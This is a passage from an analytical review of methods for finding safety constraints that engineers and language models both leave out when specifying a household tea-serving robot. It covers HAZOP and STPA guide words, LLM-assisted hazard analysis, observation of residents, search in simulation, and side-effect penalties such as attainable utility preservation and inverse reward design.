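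The β₁ term is needed because people and models may both move towards the truth as news comes in, without either copying the other. Community forecasts did tend to shift in the models' direction (a correlation of 0.20), but movement towards the truth accounted for most of that. The estimate for β₂ was 0.023 (p = 0.36), which is not statistically significant. If the models' forecast was 20 percentage points above the community's, this estimate implies a shift of about half a point towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from about half a point away from them to one and a half points towards them.

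This is weak evidence against the idea that models' errors spread quickly and widely. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled (their mean squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model), so they had little reason to defer to a model. And the community forecast is a median, so a few people copying a model would hardly change it.

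The timing is a bigger problem, because the second forecast could come as little as two months after ChatGPT's release, when probably few people were consulting it regularly. The model forecasts in the equation also came from 2025 models. If some forecasters copied ChatGPT in February 2023, they copied a different model, and this test could easily miss the copying.

Spiro also compares people's and models' errors by subject. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the community overestimated the probability of events in technology by 0.250 on average, and the models by 0.249. Across five subjects, the correlation between the community's average errors and the models' was 0.87 for those questions and −0.28 for questions settled after the release. Spiro infers that models learned existing human biases from text, and suggests that forecasters may since have started to correct for those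 biases.

Spiro's first inference supports the shared-text view because it dates the overlap to before anyone consulted a model. But it rests on five data points, and the study's design may have produced the pattern. Spiro appears to compare both periods with a single set of model errors, and 199 of the 259 questions behind those errors were settled before ChatGPT's release. In the earlier period, people and models were therefore mostly forecasting the same events, so an unexpected outcome would have shifted both sets of errors in the same direction. The later period has only 60 questions, six of them about health, and the change between the periods was not statistically significant (p = 0.92).

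The study did not record whether any particular forecaster had read a model's answer, so it provides little evidence about an engineer who has the model's list at hand.

### Siddique's arithmetic

Siddique makes the sharpest claim about the order of work, and he gives it in numbers. He supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the model's list, the four mechanisms he describes leave only part of the engineer's usual ability to find what the model missed. If q_H and q_M are the shares that the engineer and the model find alone, and r is the part of the engineer's ability that survives, then

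model-first review = q_M + (1 − q_M) × r × q_H

Siddique assumes that the model's framework leaves 80% of the possible hazards in view, and that engineers keep 30% of their effort for looking beyond the list, retain 70% of the findings the model didn't share, and have 60% of the usual time. The product is r = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The review then finds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 68% of the hazards, 17 points fewer than the 85% the engineer would have found alone.

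For separate lists, which a lead analyst merges at the end, his formula is

separate lists = 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ) × (1 − q_H)ᵏ × (1 − q_M)

where k is the number of people, ρ is how strongly everyone's omissions are correlated, and s is the chance of a shared blind spot. With three people, ρ = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the merged list covers 88%. For an engineer who writes a list first and then asks the model for gaps,

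human first = q_H + (1 − q_H) × a × (1 − v) × q_M

where a is the share of the model's suggestions that the engineer accepts (0.7), and v is how far the engineer's list limits what the model thinks of (0.3). This gives 90%, the best result of all.

Siddique says that these values are illustrative, not measured. The studies he cites on models' hazard analyses don't provide a value for q_M either. In one, 64% of a model's responses contained something useful, and in another, between 19% and 37% of the scenarios were valid. These percentages measure the quality of what the models wrote, not the share of all hazards they found.

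The 88% and the 90% are also not comparable. In the formula for separate lists, ρs = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so 12% of the hazards stay hidden however many people join in. The human-first formula has no such term and treats the model as equally likely to find any hazard that the engineer missed. The separate lists also come from three people, while the human-first list comes from one. With k = 1, the formula for separate lists gives 84%, which is less than the engineer found alone. Merging in a second list can't remove anything from the first, so the values he uses can't all be right for a single engineer.

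A fairer comparison uses the same engineer, with a full schedule, for every way of working. It also keeps the shared blind spots the same, at either none or 12% of the constraints. In the last column below, neither the engineer nor the model finds that 12%, and their other omissions are unrelated.

| | Siddique's figure | One engineer, full time, nothing shared | One engineer, full time, 12% hidden from both |
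|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Model-first review | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| Separate lists | 88% | 95% | 87% |
| Human first | 90% | 90% | 86% |

On equal terms, separate lists do slightly better than human-first review, because Siddique's merged list keeps everything the model found, while the engineer who worked first rejects some of the model's suggestions. When the engineer and the model share blind spots, both methods score only a point or two higher than the engineer alone. Model-first review still comes last by a wide margin.

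Time matters more than the table suggests. Siddique's 68% is for a schedule that managers have cut by 40%, but his 85% for the engineer alone is for a full schedule. By his rule, an engineer with 60% of the time finds 0.6 × 0.85 = 51% of the hazards, less than the 68% for the hurried review. He also writes that a shorter schedule affects the first stage of human-first work, but he leaves this out of the formula. Including the same cut there lowers the 90% for human-first work to 67%. For a team that will lose the time anyway, the adjusted formula therefore predicts that changing the order makes almost no difference.

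The low score for model-first review depends mostly on r, which depends mostly on the 30% of effort that engineers keep for looking beyond the list. Siddique assumes that 30% of the effort finds 30% of the hazards, but people usually find the obvious ones first, so the true share may well be higher. With his values for the engineer and the model, the review matches the engineer alone if r is 0.67. If r is 0.10, the model must find about 84% of the hazards by itself for the review to match the engineer (Siddique prints 74%, which doesn't follow from his formula). If the engineer never deletes a correct entry, the formula implies that a model that finds at least as many hazards as the engineer can't make the finished list worse, whatever r is.

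The nearest thing to a measurement of r comes from Shi and colleagues. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 20.6% of the time with its help and 36.7% without it, so they kept 56% of their accuracy. With Gemini, they kept 60%. If engineers reviewing a list kept the same share of their ability, Siddique's formula would give 82% or 83% for model-first review. That is a little worse than the engineer alone but well above 68%, and a model that found about 70% of the hazards would make up the difference from the engineer alone. Answering a question isn't the same as adding to a list, so the real r could be much higher or lower. But an r of 0.10 is far lower than anything Shi and colleagues observed.

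### Testing the order itself

Most of this evidence compares people who had a list or a model with people who didn't, or who had a longer list. Siddique cites a field experiment of the same kind by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, with 758 consultants. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, those who used it did 19 percentage points worse. This is strong evidence that help can do harm, but it doesn't show that the same help would have been harmless if the consultants had worked first. Siddique also mentions a tool by Shentu and Trapp that suggests further causes while a person draws a fault tree, which is close to his human-first arrangement. He calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers do the same analysis under each arrangement.

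The car experiment suggests a simple way to test this. Researchers could take a good list of constraints for the tea errand and delete some entries at random. One group of engineers would review the shortened list, and another would write their own from a blank page. A third would write their own, then read the shortened list and revise. Because the deletions are random, the missing constraints would be no harder to think of than the ones that remain, so a difference between the first two groups would come from the list. To estimate r directly, researchers would divide the number of deleted constraints that the first group restored by the number of those constraints that the second group wrote down. The third group would show whether people drop good entries of their own when the model's list doesn't contain them. All three groups would need the same amount of time, and repeating the study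 with less time would test the part of Siddique's model that makes the most difference.

Researchers should delete whole headings from the list as well as single entries. An engineer who reads that hot tea must not be spilled on the sofa, the laptop or the toddler may well think of the dog, but nothing under "hot liquids" would remind them of a loose shelf.

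## Ways of finding or limiting what both leave out

An engineer who lists constraints before reading the model's list keeps whatever they would have found alone, but this doesn't help with constraints that neither would think of. Asking a second model, or prompting the first to differ from people, helps only if the new answers happen to include the missing constraint. It is therefore useful to ask whether any other method still depends on someone recalling the constraint. Some methods require something easier, such as answering a narrow question or recognising harm shown on a screen. Others try to limit the damage without anyone naming the constraint.

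### Guide words and unsafe control actions

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability, is a method from the 1970s common in chemical plants. Analysts combine each parameter of a process, such as flow or temperature, with each of a fixed set of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, other than, and several about timing and order. For example, "flow" combined with "reverse" means a fluid running backwards through a pipe. The analysts then ask what could cause this, what would follow and what would prevent it.

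In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst starts from the system's commands instead and checks whether harm could result from omitting a command, giving it in the wrong situation, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment, so the analyst can't assume favorable conditions such as an empty kitchen.

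The table applies both sets of prompts to the command "pour tea".

| Prompt | What could happen | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No, or command not given | The robot fails to pour, and a resident with weak wrists lifts the full pot | After a failed pour, offer to try again before releasing the pot |
| More | The cup overflows | Stop two centimetres below the rim |
| Less | A thin stream runs down the outside of the pot | Tilt the pot far enough for the tea to clear the spout |
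| Reverse | The robot tips leftover tea back into the pot | Never return tea from a used cup |
| Other than | The pot still holds cleaning fluid | After cleaning, do not pour until someone has rinsed the pot |
| Given where it does harm | A child's hand is over the cup | Do not pour while a hand is near the cup |
| Given too early | The cup is not yet under the spout | Check the cup's position before tilting the pot |
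| Stopped too late | An emergency stop freezes the arm with the pot tilted | On any stop command, set the pot upright before holding still (likely to be missed) |

In free listing, an engineer would probably miss the last constraint because freezing is the safe response to most emergencies. They might write "stop at once when someone presses the button" and consider that enough. The prompt about stopping too late makes them ask what the robot is still doing after it stops moving.

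The prompts still require some recall. "Other than tea" doesn't mention cleaning fluid, so the analyst has to think of it. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) point out in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* that hazard analysis methods in general can identify the logical types of hazard, but engineers have to supply the particular events from knowledge and intuition.

Even so, the prompts can add a lot. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts HAZOP to robots by applying guide words to the conditions of each task and to the messages between person and robot. One of the robots helps frail patients stand up and walk. The robot must be in front of the patient before the patient stands up. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition identifies a hazard, in which the patient tries to stand without support and falls. Nine conditions and six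 guide words give 54 combinations for this task alone.

For each of three robots, the analysts considered between 993 and 2,520 such deviations and ended with a list of 16 to 28 hazards. Each analysis took one person less than half a month.

A safety analyst and robotics experts had identified six hazards for the walking robot in an earlier workshop. The guide words led to all six and to ten more, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The comparison is biased towards the guide words because the analyst also had diagrams of every task, which doctors had helped to check. Finding the same six hazards is also weak evidence if the analyst already knew the workshop's results. But ten extra hazards are a large gain for about two weeks' work.

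None of the 16 hazards involves an object in the room, such as a chair or a cable. Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap when they analysed a robot waiter that fetches drinks, much like the tea robot. In six sessions in 2011, they applied a related set of guide words to its tasks. They found many internal faults, such as a gripper that lets the cup slip, but the guide words gave little help in identifying what else might be in the room. A robot that moves too fast might hit a chair, which is not serious, or a child, which is, but the design they were analysing mentioned neither.

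They warn that guide words look complete, so a manufacturer may believe that its analysis is complete too. They propose another set of guide words for encounters unrelated to the robot's task. A tea robot's engineer would then have to consider the dog, although it plays no part in serving tea.

The waiter study's assumptions also ruled out a hazard before the analysis began. To keep the design simple, the team assumed that cups would have lids and that no drink would be hot enough to need special handling. Under those assumptions, nobody would apply a guide word to scalding tea. Guiochet's analysts write down every assumption and ask experts to confirm it, which at least gives the experts a chance to object.

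*EHAZOP* (2024) compares an assistive robot's behaviour with what its user expects. "Early" in this comparison means earlier than the user expects, even if the robot is on schedule. The method could reveal that the tea robot lets go of the cup before the resident has a firm hold. The robot has no fault in that case, so an analysis of failures might miss the problem.

### Giving the prompts to a model

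Working through a thousand combinations is tedious, and researchers have begun to give the job to models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that prevents a model from skipping a question. The model first names the system's controllers and their commands. For each command, the tool creates four slots, one for each kind of unsafe action, and the model must fill every slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies.

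This guarantees four questions about each command, but not that every command is on the list. If "pour tea" is missing from the model's list, the tool generates no questions about pouring. Given the same description of a system, GPT-4o produced 48 entries for unsafe actions and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. At four entries per command, that implies 12 commands in one analysis and 62 in the other.

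Tetteh and colleagues mainly measured whether their tool follows its own rules. They wrote 20 requests intended to provoke faults such as invented citations or skipped categories. The average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 when the prompt included 21 rules for good analysis. They also had the tool analyse itself and searched the results for keywords that matched its rules. A pair of strong models covered 18 of the 21 rules and all eight in a further set about record-keeping and security. No safety engineers scored the analyses independently, so these results don't show how many real hazards the tool would miss.

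*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a workflow from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS that keeps an engineer involved throughout. The engineer briefly describes the system, the model turns the description into requirements, and the engineer corrects them. The model then proposes hazards under headings based on safety standards, and the engineer removes duplicates and refines the list. Finally, the tool makes a first assessment of severity, exposure, probability and how easily people could avoid the harm.

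In a limited trial on a manufacturing task shared by people and machines, Fraunhofer IKS found that this method produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary chatbot and took less of the experts' time than a workshop. The list was still less complete than one made by experts alone. Correcting the description early helps because an omission there, such as a missing dog, affects everything that follows, but the engineer has to notice the omission.

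In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a portable system for producing drinking water. They guided a model through HAZOP in several steps with worked examples, then had experts on the system review the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Such a review can't reveal hazards that both the model and the experts overlook, and any reference list that people make has the same limit.

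Full automation gives worse results. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet, but even if 37% were valid, that would be fewer than 13. The safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures. For the tea robot, a procedure might be to keep the dog out of the kitchen, which fails whenever the resident forgets, while a lid on the cup would still work.

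Siddique cites another study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. Newer models still leave out the surroundings. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. A major failure was omitting context critical to the scenario, presumably including the conditions that make a fault dangerous. Guide words and slots can make a model consider every fault of the tea robot's arm, but someone or something has to tell it what is in the room.

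### Watching people make tea

To find unstated constraints, an observer can visit the home, watch several people carry tea, and note both what is within reach of the route and every small correction people make, such as moving a cup away from someone's elbow. If the resident steadies a shelf with one hand, the observer can see that it is loose and doesn't have to recall it.

Interviewing the resident right after they do the task can draw out their reasons. "Why did you hold the shelf?" is easier to answer than "What should the robot avoid?" because it is about something the resident has just done. The resident could also direct a visitor who follows every instruction literally. As soon as the visitor tilts the cup, the resident will say what the instructions left out.

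Constraints that everyone obeys are harder to observe. If all the residents keep their cups level, an observer has nothing to write down. A tilt sensor could help. If the cup never leans more than 15 degrees in 200 trips, that limit is a candidate constraint. But if everyone carries the cup in the right hand, that is a candidate too, so the residents still have to say which regularities matter. With a list of candidates in front of them, however, they only have to recognise the constraint, not think of it unprompted.

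An observer can learn more from a short visit by counting near misses as well as injuries. Suppose that carrying tea injures someone once in 1,000 errands and nearly injures someone once in 20. Over four weeks with five errands a day, an observer has about a 13% chance of seeing an injury but is almost certain to see a near miss. This doesn't help with hazards that have no near misses. For example, a hot glass cup on cold stone may show no sign of trouble before it cracks.

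Nobody seems to have measured how many constraints these methods add to a household robot's list. Dogramadzi and colleagues wrote in 2014 that researchers had seen little need to survey real homes because they tested personal robots only in mock homes with most real hazards removed. Incident records from other organisations are also hard to get. Siddique notes that companies usually keep incident databases closed because of liability and intellectual property, and near misses seldom reach the public injury records. The main argument for observation is that it can reveal hazards no text describes, such as an unsteady shelf.

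### Searching for harmful success

Another method is to let a simulated robot do whatever the specification permits and see what goes wrong. Researchers reward it for satisfying F(cup_on_table) AND G(NOT collision), with a small bonus for speed. They train it, or have a program search through possible movements, and keep the runs that satisfy the formula. Since spilling isn't penalized, the fastest run will probably tilt the cup if that saves time. When researchers see the tea spill, they can identify the missing constraint, that the cup must stay upright, without having had to recall it beforehand. They then add it and search again.

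This should work best for harms that save time or effort, because optimisation selects for them. Other harms turn up only by chance. If the robot scalds the dog in one of every 10,000 successful runs, researchers need about 30,000 successful runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each run lasts a minute, watching them all would take 500 hours.

Software could instead list everything that changed during a run apart from the cup's position, such as "tea: in cup, then on floor" or "pitcher: on table, then on floor". This requires no definition of harm, and a person could read many such lists in the time it takes to watch one run.

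Simulators leave things out as well. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulator of a robot in a house with connected devices, simplifies the residents and the hazards. Its motion is kinematic, meaning the program sets how things move without calculating forces. A search in such a simulator wouldn't discover that a caught cord drags a pitcher off the table unless somebody had already thought of that effect and programmed it.

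A search for missing constraints in one simulated home may also miss harms that would appear in another. The model Gemma completed 60.3% of a set of tasks in *HomeLoop*'s main house and 42.0% in ten other simulated homes. On hazard tasks, the figure fell from 70.6% to 47.1%. These tests measured Gemma's performance, not missing constraints, but they show how much its behaviour can change between homes.

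Some simulators are themselves language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes ToolEmu, in which a model imitates software tools so that researchers can see an agent's risky actions without real consequences. This takes less work than programming every tool. But a model that leaves an effect off its list of hazards may also leave it out of the world it imitates. If it reports only that the cup has reached the table, researchers won't learn that tea spilled on the floor.

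A harmful simulated run is good evidence that a constraint is missing, provided the physics is right, but a thousand harmless runs are much weaker evidence that the specification is complete. The method requires a simulator that models liquids, heat, animals and fragile objects, and a person who can recognise harm.

### Safeguards that need no complete list

The vase in the robot's way needs no constraint of its own if the robot pays a price for any large change to its surroundings. One way to set this price is attainable utility preservation, which Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe and extend. The designer gives the robot several auxiliary goals besides its task, and chooses a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

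penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the robot could go on to achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking that action. The robot then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

where R is the task reward and λ sets how cautious the robot is. The division makes the penalty relative to what the robot could achieve after the baseline action.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to serve water and to reach the door, and the robot could score 10 on each after doing nothing. A short route to the table catches the lamp cord and breaks the water pitcher, which lowers the robot's score for serving water to 2. The penalty is 8, or 0.4 after dividing by 20, the sum of the two original scores. Suppose also that the short route earns a task reward of 1 and a longer, harmless one earns 0.8. With λ = 1, the short route scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the robot takes the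 longer route. With λ = 0.4, the short route scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, so the robot takes it and breaks the pitcher.

The designer didn't have to write a constraint about cords or pitchers, but did have to choose a goal that a broken pitcher affects. Scalding the dog affects neither goal, so it incurs no penalty. The penalty measures what the robot can still do, and a robot can serve water just as well beside an injured dog. More auxiliary goals would cover more harms, but a designer who includes a goal that depends on the dog's welfare has probably already thought of the dog.

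The penalty also fails to prevent harm from doing nothing. If the baseline is to hold still, holding still always has a penalty of zero, even with a tilted pot in the robot's hand. The designer could make setting the pot upright the baseline, but that takes the same insight as writing the constraint in the table. *HomeLoop* also provides evidence against relying on inaction. In its experiments, Gemma frequently did nothing when it should have acted, although agents overall intervened wrongly more often than they failed to intervene.

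Relative reachability, a related method, penalises a robot for losing the ability to reach desirable states. Breaking a pitcher brings a large penalty because the robot can't restore it, while spilling tea that it can mop up brings a small one. The method therefore does little to prevent reversible harms, such as frightening the dog. It also fails to penalise burning the dog if the robot's description of the world doesn't include the dog's condition. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions work in which agents learn what is irreversible from the order of events. They see pitchers go from whole to broken but never back, so nobody has to label the change as permanent.

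The original form of attainable utility preservation gives no principled way to choose λ. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be small language models, and raise λ after each recorded harm. In their 2026 tests on code editing and text-based games, the rate of harm came close to their target. But λ rises only if someone or something records the harm, so a robot that scalds a dog becomes no more careful if nobody counts that as harm.

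Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes a robot cautious about situations its designer didn't have in mind. The robot considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely each would have made the designer to write the reward they did:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, test setting) × P(true reward)

Suppose the engineer tested the robot in a kitchen without a dog. The robot would have behaved the same way there whether the true reward counted scalding a dog as terrible or ignored dogs, so the written reward isn't evidence for one over the other. The robot still considers both possible, and if it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, it keeps the tea away from the dog.

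With this method, what the robot infers from a constraint the engineer left out depends on what was in the test kitchen. If the engineer tested with empty cups, the robot may have tilted them without doing any harm. Unless it distinguishes full cups from empty ones, it can conclude that tilting is acceptable. The method also needs the hazard to look unfamiliar. It might make the robot avoid a dog, but it wouldn't make the robot more careful around a loose shelf that looks like every other shelf. It might also make the robot avoid a new tablecloth, and a robot that avoids everything new would often fail to serve tea. The original tests used small simulated worlds, and there seem to be no recent tests in realistic homes.

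### Matching methods to hazards

The most promising method differs among the four groups of constraints.

| Group | Most promising method | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Often written: keep off the hot stove | A list by either author, checked with guide words | Someone who includes the stove in the description |
| Known to all and seldom written: keep the cup upright | Search in simulation, or measuring how people carry cups | A simulator with liquids, or a sensor, and a person to confirm the constraint |
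| Rare but documented: no hot glass cup on cold stone | Searching injury records, with guide words about temperature | A record that says what the cup was standing on |
| Rare and unwritten: no weight on the loose shelf | A visit to the home and an interview | A resident who knows about the shelf, or a visitor who sees it move |

Thinking of the constraint that the cup must stay upright is harder than getting people to accept it, because almost anyone will agree once they see tea on the floor. A search in simulation is therefore worth the effort even if it finds only ordinary failures. Simulation is much less useful for the glass cup, since few household simulators are likely to calculate how glass cracks when it cools unevenly. A model given the relevant injury records and asked about sudden temperature changes is more likely to identify that risk.

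No method deals well with hazards that are both rare and unwritten. A visitor may never touch the loose shelf, a simulator won't contain it unless someone has reported it, and a robot with a side-effect penalty may not foresee that the shelf will give way. Guide words can't reveal that this shelf is loose, but they can lead to a rule that covers it. Applying "no" to the assumption that a surface will hold the cup suggests that the robot should press lightly on any unfamiliar surface before letting go. This takes a few seconds and would protect the cup even if nobody knew about the shelf. It would not stop the robot from putting the cup on the arm of the grandfather's chair, because the arm is firm.
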